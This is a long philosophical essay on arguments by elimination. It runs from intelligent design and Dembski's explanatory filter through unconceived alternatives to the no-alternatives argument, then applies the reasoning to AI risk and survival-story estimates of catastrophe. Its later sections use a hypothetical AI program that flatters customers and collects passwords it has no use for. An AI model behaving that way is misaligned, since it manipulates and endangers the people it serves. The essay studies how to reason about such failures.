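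Behe and Minnich had both proposed an experiment in which researchers would try to get a flagellum to evolve in the laboratory. Neither they nor anyone else had carried it out. Behe acknowledged that it could not reproduce real conditions, and Minnich agreed that it, too, would be a test of evolution.

DeWolf and colleagues object that Jones ignored Minnich's experiments. Minnich had disabled genes in bacteria and presented results suggesting that the flagellum needs all thirty-five of the genes involved. Jones should have discussed this research, but it supports only the observation that today's flagellum stops working without one of its parts. The disputed step is the inference that the flagellum could not have evolved, and disabling genes in a modern bacterium cannot show what its ancestors used them for.

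### The positive argument

The movement's strongest reply is that it never relied on elimination alone. Behe and Minnich both told the court that we infer design when we see a "purposeful arrangement of parts". The more parts there are, and the more intricately they fit together, the stronger the inference. Behe said that living cells give an overwhelming appearance of design, and that only intelligence has been shown to produce so strong an appearance. He compared this reasoning to the clergyman William Paley's argument, made about two centuries ago, that anyone who found a watch would conclude that somebody had made it.

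DeWolf and colleagues say that irreducible complexity is evidence *for* design. They quote Minnich and the philosopher Stephen Meyer, who argue that intelligence or engineering played a role in every irreducibly complex system whose origin we know. Astronomers who search for signals from other civilisations reason similarly, looking for patterns that natural processes are unlikely to produce. DeWolf and colleagues therefore see the choice between design and natural selection as "an actual, logical dualism" rather than a contrived one, because it is based on what we know each cause can do.

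Jones answered that the comparison with human artefacts is weak. Watches do not reproduce, vary from one generation to the next or undergo natural selection. We also know who makes watches, how and for what purpose, whereas supporters of intelligent design decline to say who the designer is and propose no mechanism. Jones added that the inference has no quantitative measure. Behe had called it quantitative, but in the Talk.Origins Archive transcript he says, "I have not put numbers on it", and appeals to intuitive judgement.

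Jones was a little unfair to Behe when he wrote that Behe's only answer to these differences was that the inference still works in science fiction films. Behe did mention the films, but he also gave a better example. An archaeologist who found a complex machine on the moon would know that someone had designed it, even without knowing who. That is surely right, so we can sometimes recognise design before we know anything about the designer. The inference works for the machine because we know of no natural process that makes such things. For living things, evolution is a candidate, and the dispute is over what it can do.

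The positive argument for design therefore depends on the negative argument against evolution. To say that only intelligence is known to produce such arrangements, someone must already have decided that natural selection did not produce the cell. The list of irreducibly complex systems with known origins has the same weakness. It contains only things people made, because the origins of the biological systems that might belong on it are in dispute.

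Rothschild's questions about archaeology exposed another difficulty. He suggested that an archaeologist could test whether a hollowed stone was a bowl by trying to make one with the tools of the period. Behe replied that if the local people could not have made it, and it was complex enough, the archaeologist would look for another designer, perhaps some passing nomads, rather than conclude that nobody had designed it. This is sensible if the archaeologist has independent evidence of nomads, but when we know nothing about the possible designers, it means that no failed attempt could ever count against design. Dembski and Sober disagree about whether design can be made to predict anything.

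Calling the dualism "logical" also doesn't show that evolution and design are the only two options. To show that criticism of Darwinian theory is respectable, DeWolf and colleagues cite three scientists who reject intelligent design: Lynn Margulis, Stuart Kauffman and Stanley Salthe. Kauffman, who studies complex systems, thought there was a limit to the complexity that mutation and selection can assemble. All three doubted that mutation and selection were enough, but none concluded that there was a designer. They are counterexamples to the dualism in the Dover case, as Wickramasinghe was in the Arkansas case.

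### Should a judge have decided this?

DeWolf and colleagues argue that Jones could have decided the case on the board's religious motives alone, without ruling on what counts as science. Jay Wexler, a law professor and critic of intelligent design, agrees that judges should not decide such questions. The philosopher Bradley Monton points out that a theory can be wrong and still be scientific, as Newton's physics is. This is a good objection to Jones's third ground, because even a complete refutation of Behe would show only that he was wrong.

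DeWolf and colleagues also report that about 91 percent of Jones's section on science came almost word for word from the parents' lawyers. The lawyers' draft, archived by Talk.Origins as *Plaintiffs' Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, does follow much the same course. The ruling should therefore not count as an independent scientific verdict. But who drafted the reasoning about the false dichotomy doesn't affect how good it is, and anyone can check it without relying on the judge's authority.

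### Four objections

People who cite the Dover ruling often conflate four objections that attack different parts of the argument. One way to separate them is to ask which would still hold if someone proved that natural selection could not have produced the flagellum.

The objection that *the options are not exhaustive* would still stand. Some other natural process might be responsible, including one that nobody has thought of. This is the false dichotomy in the step from "not evolution" to "design". Supporters of design could answer it with a nearly complete list of possible explanations, or with evidence that favours design over the other possibilities too.

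A proof that evolution cannot explain a feature would answer the objection that *what is unexplained today may be explained tomorrow*. That objection applies to an earlier step, from "nobody has explained this" to "evolution cannot explain this", and it would apply even if design and evolution were the only two options. Miller and Padian gave several examples of features that *Of Pandas and People* said had no natural explanation, and for which biologists later found one. Padian put the point as "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". That is too sweeping, because a long and careful search that finds nothing does count against a hypothesis if we had good reason to expect it to find something. How much the absence counts depends on how hard people have looked, and it counts for very little if nobody has seriously begun to look.

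A proof that evolution failed would also remove the objection that *the burden of proof on the rival is unreasonable*, since the proof would not depend on asking too much of evolution. This objection is about the evidence already available, whereas the previous one is about evidence that may turn up later. Jones made it after describing Behe's response to the fifty-eight articles. If a critic demands every mutation in order, any theory about the distant past will fail, and its failure shows only that the demand is unreasonable. The remedy is to hold both theories to the same standard. That standard can be high, but it is unfair to apply it only to the theory one hopes to eliminate.

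The objection that supernatural causes cannot be tested would survive too, but it is aimed at intelligent design itself, not at the argument by elimination. The objection also depends on the designer being supernatural. DeWolf and colleagues insist that intelligent design makes no claim about this, but Jones relied partly on Behe's own statement that it was "implausible that the designer is a natural entity". If somebody proposed instead that visitors from another planet had built the first flagellum, this objection would fail, but the objection to the false dichotomy would still apply.

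## Why the favoured explanation must make predictions of its own

Behe told the Dover court that he had not quantified the inference to design. William Dembski had already tried to do so in his 1998 book, *The Design Inference*, which gives a procedure called the explanatory filter for deciding whether something is due to regularity, chance or design. The book takes no position on evolution, but its reasoning has the same form as Behe's.

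### The explanatory filter

In a review published in 1999, Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, describe a procedure that comes down to three steps:

1. If the event was highly probable, accept regularity as the explanation. Otherwise, reject regularity and go on.
2. If the event was very improbable and also fits an independent pattern, reject chance and go on. Otherwise, accept chance.
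3. Accept design.

In *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published by Metanexus, Dembski calls an event "specified" if it fits an independent pattern. An arrow in a small target is evidence of aim, but not if someone painted the target around the arrow after it landed. Dembski needs the specification condition because very improbable things happen all the time. Any exact sequence of a thousand coin tosses is extremely improbable, yet one occurs whenever somebody tosses a coin a thousand times.

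Dembski (2012), in *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, argues that how improbable an event must be to rule out chance depends on how many opportunities it had to occur or to be specified. He rejects chance if, even with all those opportunities, the event would more likely than not never have happened. To find the largest possible number of opportunities, he allows for 10^80 particles in the universe, each changing state up to 10^45 times a second for 10^25 seconds. That makes 10^150 changes, so he rejects chance for any specified event with a probability below 1 in 2 × 10^150. Fitelson and colleagues reply that the number of events anyone could describe has no bearing on how improbable those events can be.

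One of Dembski's main examples is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who decided which party came first on the ballot. He said he drew the order at random, but the Democrats came first in 40 of 41 elections. A fair draw would favour them that heavily only about once in 50 billion tries. Dembski also thinks it unlikely that Caputo used a biased method by honest mistake. With regularity and chance gone, only design remains, which here means that Caputo cheated. (The state's Supreme Court suggested safeguards but did not find that he had.)

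Fitelson and colleagues agree that the record is evidence of cheating, but their reason is simpler. A cheat would be far more likely than a fair draw to put the Democrats first almost every time. Dembski objects that this comparison depends on first choosing the right event, "at least 40 Democrats", and that only his approach explains the choice. But the comparison also works with the exact sequence of 41 results, which doesn't require choosing an event. A fair draw had about 1 chance in 2.2 trillion of producing that sequence. If we suppose that a cheat would favour the Democrats 98 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 1 in 112. The sequence therefore favours cheating by about 20 billion to one.

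The filter has no step for working out how probable the evidence would be if design were true. It arrives at design by rejecting regularity and chance. Dembski makes the list of explanations complete by defining design as whatever is neither of these, but this makes "design" another name for the catch-all, with no mention of a designer. Fitelson and colleagues point out that in the book Dembski allowed that design might have causes other than intelligence, though he later seemed to drop the idea.

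Dembski answers on Metanexus that his explanatory filter is not purely eliminative, because anyone using it must first identify all the relevant chance hypotheses. But meeting that requirement still doesn't test the design hypothesis itself. The requirement would also have prevented Paley from inferring a watchmaker until he had considered every chance process that might have made the watch. Fitelson and colleagues therefore think that supporters of design should avoid the filter too.

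In 2008 Dembski wrote that he had "pretty much dispensed with" the filter because it suggested that chance, necessity and design exclude one another. In 2020, in *Retirement ≠ Repudiation*, he called that remark an unnecessary concession to critics and said the filter was fine. The second edition of his book, written with the software engineer Winston Ewert and published in 2023, relies on a measure of how much shorter a description of a thing is than the thing itself. The Panda's Thumb's *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (2026) objects that Dembski and Ewert never connect this measure to fitness or show that natural selection cannot produce high values of it. For example, a whale that grew up to look exactly like a sequoia would score well but would soon die. The new measure may show that something has a pattern, but not which cause was more likely to produce it.

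### Improbable results and false theories

Much of the filter's appeal comes from an argument that sounds like common sense but is invalid: if hypothesis H is true, this result is very improbable; the result happened; so H is probably false. Suppose Jones buys one of the million tickets in a fair lottery and wins. His win had a probability of one in a million if the lottery was fair, so by this argument the lottery was probably rigged. But somebody had to win, and we could have said the same about any winner, so we would have to conclude that every fair lottery of this kind was probably rigged.

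If H means that a result *cannot* happen, and it happens, then H is false. The argument resembles this valid one, but Sober shows in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that the reasoning fails when "cannot" is weakened to "probably will not". A good theory of a roulette wheel gives double zero a probability of 1/38 on each spin. In 3,800 spins we should therefore expect about 100 double zeros, yet any exact sequence containing 100 of them has a probability of less than 1 in 10^200. A theory that is right about many separate events will nearly always give the whole collection of them a very low probability.

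Opponents of design also make this mistake. Sober cites Richard Dawkins, who estimated that there are 100 billion billion suitable planets and proposed rejecting any theory of the origin of life that makes life on earth less probable than 1 in that number.

A result that is improbable under H need not even count against H, as Sober shows with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet brings one of his employer's two urns. In one, 2 percent of the balls are white, and in the other, 0.0001 percent are. The employer draws a white ball. This was improbable if the valet brought the first urn, but 20,000 times less probable if he brought the other, so it is strong evidence that he brought the first.

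Sober concludes that, unless a hypothesis contradicts what we observe, evidence counts for or against it only in comparison with another hypothesis. Without a contradiction, we need an extra premise to get from "the result is improbable if H is true" to "H is improbable". One premise that works is that H was no more probable beforehand than the result. Bayes' theorem then guarantees that H is now at least as improbable as the result would be if H were true. But this premise is absurd in the lottery case, because we were nearly certain that the lottery was fair, and Jones's win had one chance in a million.

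To interpret Jones's lottery win, we need to know how probable it was on the other explanations and how plausible those were beforehand. If someone rigged the draw for Jones, his win was certain, so the win favours rigging over a fair draw by a million to one. If we had given such a plot one chance in a billion, it now has about one in a thousand, and we should still believe the lottery was fair. If Jones's cousin ran the draw and we had given the plot one chance in a hundred, the odds are now about 10,000 to 1 that the cousin cheated.

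Now suppose the accusation is only that *somebody* rigged the lottery, for a person we know nothing about. Such a plot would be no more likely to favour Jones than any other ticket holder. His win therefore has a probability of one in a million whether or not there was a plot, so it is no evidence of one.

The filter gives strange results about lotteries because it leaves out these comparisons. Fitelson and colleagues imagine that Jones wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets. If this were the only lottery in the history of the universe, and the filter's other conditions held, the filter would reject chance even if nobody had any reason to suspect Jones. If there were about 7,000 such lotteries, it would retain chance even if his cousin ran the draw.

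Dembski has a good counterexample to relying on comparison alone. One urn holds five white balls and five black, and another holds seven white and three black. Someone tells us that a thousand random draws from one of them, with the ball put back each time, were all white. The evidence favours the second urn by a factor of about 10^146, but any sensible person would conclude instead that the draws were not random. Dembski is right that the better of two explanations can still be terrible. But we doubt both urns because we can easily think of a third explanation, such as a person picking out white balls on purpose, and we prefer it because it makes a thousand white balls likely.

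### The designer's aims

Sober applies this to the eye. Behe and his colleagues say that evolution makes its features very improbable. Even if they are right, the features favour design only if a designer was more likely to produce them than evolution was, and Sober says "we do not know" how likely a designer was to do so. A designer might have wanted exactly this eye, a quite different one, or no eyes at all. He might also have lacked the ability to make this one. Without information about the designer, the design hypothesis doesn't predict the eye's features, just as a plot to rig the lottery for nobody in particular doesn't predict who will win.

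Supporters of design could say that the designer wanted the eye to have exactly these features and was able to produce them, which would make the features certain. But this only adds the observation to the hypothesis. Supporters of natural selection could do the same by saying that natural selection gave the eye exactly these features. Both hypotheses would then make the evidence certain, so it could not favour either one.

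Sober uses another example to show why a high likelihood is not enough. People in a house hear a rumbling noise from the attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, a noise like that would be very probable, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood. But the hypothesis was extremely improbable before anyone heard the noise, and it remains so afterwards. Adding details to a hypothesis until it fits the evidence perfectly tends to create the same problem, because each detail that has no other support makes the hypothesis less plausible.

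For this reason, Sober requires that information about the designer's aims and abilities be "independently attested", meaning that we have grounds for it other than the feature we are trying to explain. We have such grounds for Caputo because we knew, before looking at his ballots, which party he belonged to and that officials sometimes cheat.

Lutz (2025) goes further in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, a paper for a volume that Dembski is co-editing. Lutz argues that for any designer who would probably make a certain thing, we can describe another who probably would not. Lutz concludes that the bare claim that there is some designer makes no observation more or less probable, so by Bayes' theorem no observation can make the claim more or less probable. Sober's conclusion that we do not know the likelihood is easier to defend, because Lutz's argument does not rule out that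 most possible designers would like complicated machines. But someone who believed this would need evidence about designers to persuade anyone else.

Lutz thinks a more specific theory of design could be testable. If designers answered questions, or left writing on untouched stone, we might learn what they intend and what else to expect from them.

Dembski complains that Sober's own probabilities are "probabilities in name only", and the criticism is fair. Sober has written that the intricacy of living things is more probable given natural selection than given design, but he gives no numbers. A comparison can do without exact numbers, as it did for Caputo, but it needs some reason to think one likelihood is higher. "Natural selection produced the eye" is not much more specific than "a designer produced the eye". But if neither side can say how probable the eye's features were, the eye favours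 neither explanation, and supporters of design cannot use it as evidence.

### Recognising an unknown designer

Dembski's main reply is that we infer design "regularly and reliably" without knowing who the designer was or what he was likely to do. Archaeologists recognise tools, codebreakers recognise messages, and detectives can often tell that a death was murder before they have a suspect. In the film *Contact*, astronomers receive a long series of prime numbers from space and conclude that somebody sent it. Dembski also quotes Sober as granting that archaeologists can identify something as a tool without knowing what it was for.

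Sober answers that in familiar cases we know a lot about the *kind* of designer. We are confident that someone carved Mount Rushmore because it is the sort of thing people make. A pathologist who finds arsenic in a body may have no suspect, but she knows that people sometimes want each other dead and that some of them can get arsenic. An archaeologist with a puzzling stone tool knows that people lived nearby, had hands and chipped stone. We have no such knowledge about a designer of the bacterial flagellum. If the designers were human, its features are extremely improbable, since people could not have built one. If they were not, we have to average the probability of those features over every possible designer, and nobody knows how to do that.

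The signal in *Contact* is a harder case, because nobody has met the senders. But the astronomers assume that the senders can count and want to be noticed. Those assumptions make a series of primes fairly likely, and no known natural process does. The assumptions are modest, because one species that counts and sends radio signals already exists. Behe's archaeologist could reason the same way about a machine on the moon. The assumptions might be wrong, but we can state them and test them against the next signal.

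Dembski argues that this gets the order backwards. To learn what designers tend to make, we must already have recognised some things as designed, so we could never begin to learn it from experience. But we can start from our own experience of designing, since each of us has made things on purpose and knows something about what that involves.

He also says that designers are inventors, and that we cannot predict what an inventor will do "short of becoming that inventor". This hurts his own case, because if design gives us no idea what to expect, it gives us no reason to expect a flagellum, and finding one is not evidence for design.

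### When a failure favours a theory

The same reasoning applies to a theory of AI risk. Let F be the failure of an alignment method, T the favoured theory and R some rival explanation. F favours T over R only if

P(F | T) > P(F | R)

To use this condition, we need to specify the rival R and know roughly how probable theory T made the failure. A failure therefore supports a theory only against named rivals that made the failure less likely. To say that the failure confirms T outright, we would also need to know how probable the failure is under the catch-all hypothesis, which nobody knows.

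When the program learned to flatter customers, the commentator blamed power-seeking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of flattery was 0.3 if he is right, 0.05 if the firm's methods were sound, and 0.9 if rushed reviewers rewarded whatever sounded pleasant. The failure then favours his theory over sound methods by six to one, but favours the rushed-reviewer explanation over his theory by three to one. He can call the failure evidence for his theory only if he says which rival explanation he is comparing it with.

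He might reply that his theory made flattery almost certain, because an AI seeking power would flatter people to win their trust. But if the program had been rude, he could have said that it was trying to intimidate them. If he can adjust his theory to fit any behaviour, he is like someone who says that the designer wanted whatever we find. He should instead predict in advance something that his theory makes likely and rushed reviewers do not. The firm could give its reviewers an hour for each answer instead of ten seconds and train the program again. If the flattery disappears, the reviewers' rushing was probably the cause. If it persists, and the program also starts collecting passwords it has no use for, he has evidence that rushed reviewers cannot explain.

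## How to judge whether the list of explanations is complete

Suppose the firm gives its reviewers more time, the flattery persists, and the program starts collecting passwords. The commentator's theory now explains the program's behaviour better than every alternative he named. But an outsider could have caused the same behaviour by tampering with the program to rob its customers, and the commentator never considered that. Doing better than the named alternatives makes his theory probably true only if the explanations he considered probably included the true one.

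### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers call the step from "this is the best explanation we have" to "this is true" inference to the best explanation. Bas van Fraassen made the best-known objection to it in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). We can compare only the explanations that somebody has thought of, so the one we choose may be the best of a bad lot. To believe it, we must already think the truth is more likely to be on our list than off it, and we cannot learn that by comparing the explanations we have.

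Van Fraassen gives the example of a horse race. You think one of the first six horses will win, and that number 1 is the best of them, but you might still give number 1 only a 25 percent chance of winning. Suppose you look away and hear a great cheer at the finish. Your best explanation is that number 1 has won, but you are no more entitled to believe it than you were before the cheer.

Van Fraassen also offers a more aggressive argument. There are surely many theories nobody has formulated that would explain the evidence as well as our best one does. They contradict one another, so most of them are false. If all we know about our own theory is that it belongs to this class, it is very probably false too. Van Fraassen admits that he thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, and he uses it only against people who treat inference to the best explanation as a basic rule. One weak point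 is the assumption that this is all we know, since we often also know how hard people have tried to find a better theory, for example.

Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, replies that if the objection is a serious problem for this kind of inference, it is one for every kind. That seems right, since Bayes' theorem also gives poor results when we misjudge the catch-all. But the commentator still has to find out whether his list leaves out the true explanation.

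Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, tries to build that check into the inference. He imagines waking up to a filthy kitchen in a flat he shares with two people and immediately blaming the one he is on bad terms with. He is too angry to consider that the other could have done it. Her guilt is the best explanation he has thought of, but he isn't justified in believing it. Davey therefore requires that an explanation be the best of all those *easily available*, including any that would occur to us after a calm minute or that a knowledgeable friend could supply. We can then use the inference only late in an inquiry, when we already know the subject fairly well. This requirement deals with carelessness, but whether careful people also miss good explanations is partly a historical question.

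### What Darwin missed

Van Fraassen raised the possibility of a bad lot, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly end up with one. His example in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006) is the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868.

Darwin proposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules. They circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the eggs and sperm, which carry them to the offspring, where they direct its growth. The theory, which he named pangenesis, explained a great deal. According to it, children resemble their parents because they receive gemmules from them. Some animals can regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound, and a grandparent's features can reappear because gemmules can lie dormant for generations. The theory also explained how offspring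 could inherit changes that a parent acquired during its life, which Darwin believed they did.

Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis" in public, but he was much more confident in private. He told his friend Joseph Hooker he felt sure that if the theory failed now, it would reappear one day, "begotten by some other father".

In Darwin's theory of inheritance, the parent's body produces the features of the child's body. Stanford argues that Darwin failed to conceive of a different kind of theory, in which both bodies develop from the same inherited material, much as two loaves are alike because they were made from one recipe. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, accept Stanford's account of Darwin's own thinking. They add that Darwin did not recognise such a theory as a serious competitor even when his cousin Francis Galton presented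 one. This may be partly because his own theory was old. According to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010), he first worked it out in the 1840s, and by 1868 it no longer fitted what biologists were learning about cells.

Novick and Scholl object that pangenesis misled Darwin but not biology. The critic George Henry Lewes agreed that it brought together more facts than any earlier theory, but complained that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed its unproven assumptions: that gemmules exist, have two separate kinds of affinity, and multiply by division. Both wanted evidence, apart from the facts of heredity, that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin said. Sober asks for the same kind of evidence about a designer. Novick and Scholl argue that later biologists kept to this standard, and that geneticists eventually met it by tracing hereditary differences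 to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Stanford has discredited biology as a whole. It also shows that people can have good reason to distrust the best available explanation without having a better one. Lewes and Delpino knew nothing about genetics, but they could see that pangenesis had very little support beyond the lack of a better explanation.

### How much the history proves

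Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets out Stanford's argument. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their successful theories, so present scientists fail in the same way. We should therefore not believe our best theories insofar as they rest on eliminative inference.

The last qualification matters. If we know that one of five people committed a murder, and the evidence clears four of them, the fifth is guilty, and Darwin's mistake about heredity gives us no reason to doubt it. Magnus calls an argument "wholesale" if it casts doubt on all of science at once, and "retail" if it has to be made case by case. He thinks Stanford's argument works only as a retail argument.

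One of Magnus's reasons is that whether an alternative is serious depends on what people know at the time. In 1785 physicists had observed only objects that moved far too slowly for the effects of relativity to show. Their observations were compatible with relativity, but they would have had no reason to take it seriously. We also ignore the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation. We would change our minds if we woke up outside it, but that doesn't make us unreasonable now. Magnus is right that we can't blame the physicists of 1785. But their theory was wrong about fast-moving objects, so a reasonable list of explanations can still be inadequate if we want to use the theory in conditions nobody has observed.

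Ruhmkorff raises a more basic objection in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. He argues that Stanford's cases show at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that any exist now. If a man never notices his keys when they are on the kitchen table, his failure to see them there is no evidence either way. The history therefore removes one reason for confidence in a theory without showing that the theory is false.

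Ruhmkorff also describes possible evidence that the list is complete. A theory would have to remain stable for a long time despite vigorous attempts to replace it, and fit well with theories in other fields. We would also need reasons to think that people would have found any alternative that existed, for instance because funders had supported unpopular views. All this could take generations. Ruhmkorff compares scientists to the masons who began a cathedral knowing they would not live to see it finished. He tentatively suggests that, in the meantime, scientists may be either optimistic or pessimistic about their best theories. This seems reasonable for someone choosing what to work on, but less so for someone who wants other people to act on the theory.

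Feeling that a list is complete is weak evidence that it is, since the scientists Stanford studied felt the same way about incomplete lists. A list can also cover every possibility and still be too crude to use. In Ruhmkorff's example, humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both or not at all. As geneticists collected more data, the debate shifted to *how much* modern humans had interbred with various archaic populations.

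### Reasonable doubt

A criminal court can't wait generations for a missing explanation to turn up. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, asks when jurors should acquit because something may have happened that nobody in the courtroom has thought of. The mere possibility can't be enough, because it always exists. Jellema argues that doubt is reasonable when there is good evidence that some plausible scenario, which nobody has thought of, would make the defendant innocent. Such evidence could be that the police considered only one suspect from the start, or that the prosecution and the defence both told stories that make no sense.

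Adding "something else happened" to the list and comparing it with the other stories doesn't solve this. Jellema shows why with an example from the philosopher Finnur Dellsén. You come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables gone. A burglary would explain all of this, and even the story that aliens broke in and danced wildly to ska music explains more than "it wasn't a burglary", which explains nothing. If we judge only by how well each story explains the facts, "something else" will lose to any story, however silly. Probabilities don't help much either, since "something else" is the catch-all again. Jellema concludes that whether the list is complete is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

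He illustrates what counts as evidence with two detectives. The first is lazy and biased. When she arrives at a jewellery shop, the staff have already caught the robber, who confesses, and a camera has filmed him. She takes a few sloppy statements and leaves. The second is clever, fair and hard-working, but her murder case is full of conflicting witnesses and possible leads. She has a suspect with a motive, and she has tried hard to think of another explanation and failed, but she still can't see how everything fits together.

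Jellema says the lazy detective is justified in believing she has missed nothing, but the good one is not. He is arguing against the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who holds that a list is good enough if the investigators compiled it responsibly. For Jellema, a careful investigation is important evidence that the list is complete, but so are the quality of the explanations already on it, the quality of the evidence and the simplicity of the case. He gives no formula for weighing these, and there probably isn't one. But the example is convincing, because the good detective's case is so difficult that her failure to find another explanation means less, even though she searched harder than her colleague.

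### The no-alternatives argument

Her failure is still some evidence that the list is complete. Physicists have a similar problem with string theory, which experiments cannot yet test. Many of them trust it anyway, partly because decades of work have produced nothing they regard as a real alternative. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that this can be a legitimate reason to trust a theory. Its theorem is the best available support for arguing from a lack of rivals.

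String theory does not predict that physicists will fail to find a rival to it, so the failure can't support the theory in the way that a successful prediction would. Dawid and colleagues connect the two through the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Their argument uses four quantities, and the letters have new meanings here:

- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations.
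- Y is the number of alternatives that satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
- F is the fact that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and have not found one.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, which includes the limits of the scientists' ability and resources.

They make five assumptions:

1. If we already knew how many alternatives there were, learning F would not change our opinion of T.
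2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that we consider possible, the smaller number makes T more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes a failed search more likely.

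The fourth assumption reflects that scientists have no perfect way to pick out the right theory. If many theories fit the data, the one they found is more likely to be wrong. Together, the five assumptions imply that P(T | F) is greater than P(T), which means that failing to find an alternative confirms the theory. This holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

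For example, suppose that there are either no alternatives or two, and that we consider these equally likely. If there are none, the theory is adequate with probability 0.9. If there are two, the probability is 0.3. Before the search, then, the probability of T is the average, 0.6. If there are no alternatives, the search is bound to find none. If there are two, suppose that it would miss both of them 40 percent of the time. The probability of finding nothing is then

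P(F) = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7

and the probability of T after finding nothing is

P(T | F) = [(0.5 × 1 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3)] / 0.7 = 0.51 / 0.7, or about 0.73.

A worse search would do much less for the theory:

| Chance of missing both alternatives | Probability of no alternatives, after finding none | Probability of T, after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
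| 90% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Even a perfect search for rival explanations can't raise the probability of T above 0.9, because a theory with no rivals may still be wrong. A search that was certain to find none doesn't change that probability.

The result also depends on how much the number of alternatives matters to T. If we had used 0.65 and 0.55 in place of 0.9 and 0.3, the search that misses 40 percent of the time would have raised T only from 0.6 to 0.62. Critics have focused on this kind of choice. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, reports Menon's objection that the argument significantly supports a theory only for people who start with implausibly fine-tuned probabilities. Dawid has answered that the probabilities the argument needs are reasonable in a field with a record of success. He also insists, in *The Significance of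 Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), that support of this kind is never conclusive.

### When the problem is simply hard

We rarely know how good a search was. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search can also confirm that the problem is hard, perhaps more strongly than it confirms the theory.

Suppose we think the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The search would miss both alternatives 40 percent of the time if the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time if it is hard. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to about 0.58, and the probability of T rises from 0.6 to about 0.66. The theory has become more probable, but the hypothesis that we weren't capable of finding a rival has gained slightly more. Jellema's good detective is in this position. Dawid and colleagues concede that nothing general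 can be proved about which will gain more, because it depends on the numbers.

They suggest using a field's record to improve their estimates. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made successful predictions, those theories probably had few alternatives, and the new theory may have few as well. They call this the meta-inductive argument and admit that they have only sketched it. Wolf, who applies their approach to the early expansion of the universe, thinks a lack of alternatives means little without support from an argument like this one. The no-alternatives argument is therefore much weaker in a young field, where few theories have had time to make successful predictions.

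It also matters how specific the theory is. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that the Higgs mechanism explained why some particles have mass, because they could find no alternative that fitted the data. But the mechanism could work in several ways, and Dawid and colleagues note that physicists had no particular trust in any one version. The failure to find alternatives supported only the general idea, because each specific version did have alternatives.

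### What makes a search good

The table suggests that, in any field, we should judge an argument from a lack of alternatives by whether the search would probably have found an alternative if one existed.

For this reason, it matters how long people have searched, but years alone are a poor measure of how much they have searched. A problem that three people have worked on occasionally for fifty years may have had less attention than one that a thousand people worked on for five.

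They must also have searched widely. Magnus, drawing on the historian Thomas Kuhn, says that scientists normally work within a shared framework and don't question all of it at once. This helps them make progress, but it also leads them to look for alternatives in the same places. Wolf gives the example of string theorists, who regard their theory as the only serious candidate for a theory of all the forces. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a competing approach called loop quantum gravity, says that its supporters also call it the "only game in town". Each group is right if we accept its assumptions.

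Whether people searched independently can matter more than how many searched. Suppose nine teams look for an alternative and each has a 90 percent chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.9^9, or about 39 percent. Together, the nine poor searches are then as good as the better search in the example. But if all nine teams trained under the same people and dismiss the same ideas, they may miss the same things, and the chance that all nine miss it could stay close to 90 percent.

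Finally, the search must have found no alternatives. In the worked example, discovering a single alternative would show that there were two, and T would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Wolf considers it too early to use the argument to support cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded dramatically soon after it began, because physicists are still assessing viable alternatives. People attached to a theory can easily overlook a rival that someone has already suggested to them, as Darwin did with Galton's. Researchers have already proposed several accounts of why AI systems misbehave, so nobody can defend one of them by arguing that there are no others.

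## Estimating AI catastrophe by ruling out ways to survive

Some arguments by elimination estimate the risk of AI catastrophe without explaining why AI systems misbehave. They list the ways humanity could survive advanced AI, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and treat the probability that all of them fail as the probability of catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a way for one of these premises to be false.

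This is a better starting point than the creationists' two models, because humanity will either survive or not, and there is no third possibility. But the survival stories may not cover every way of surviving.

Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, if its numbers collapse for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. An AI government that left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives would not count as destruction.

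### Four survival stories

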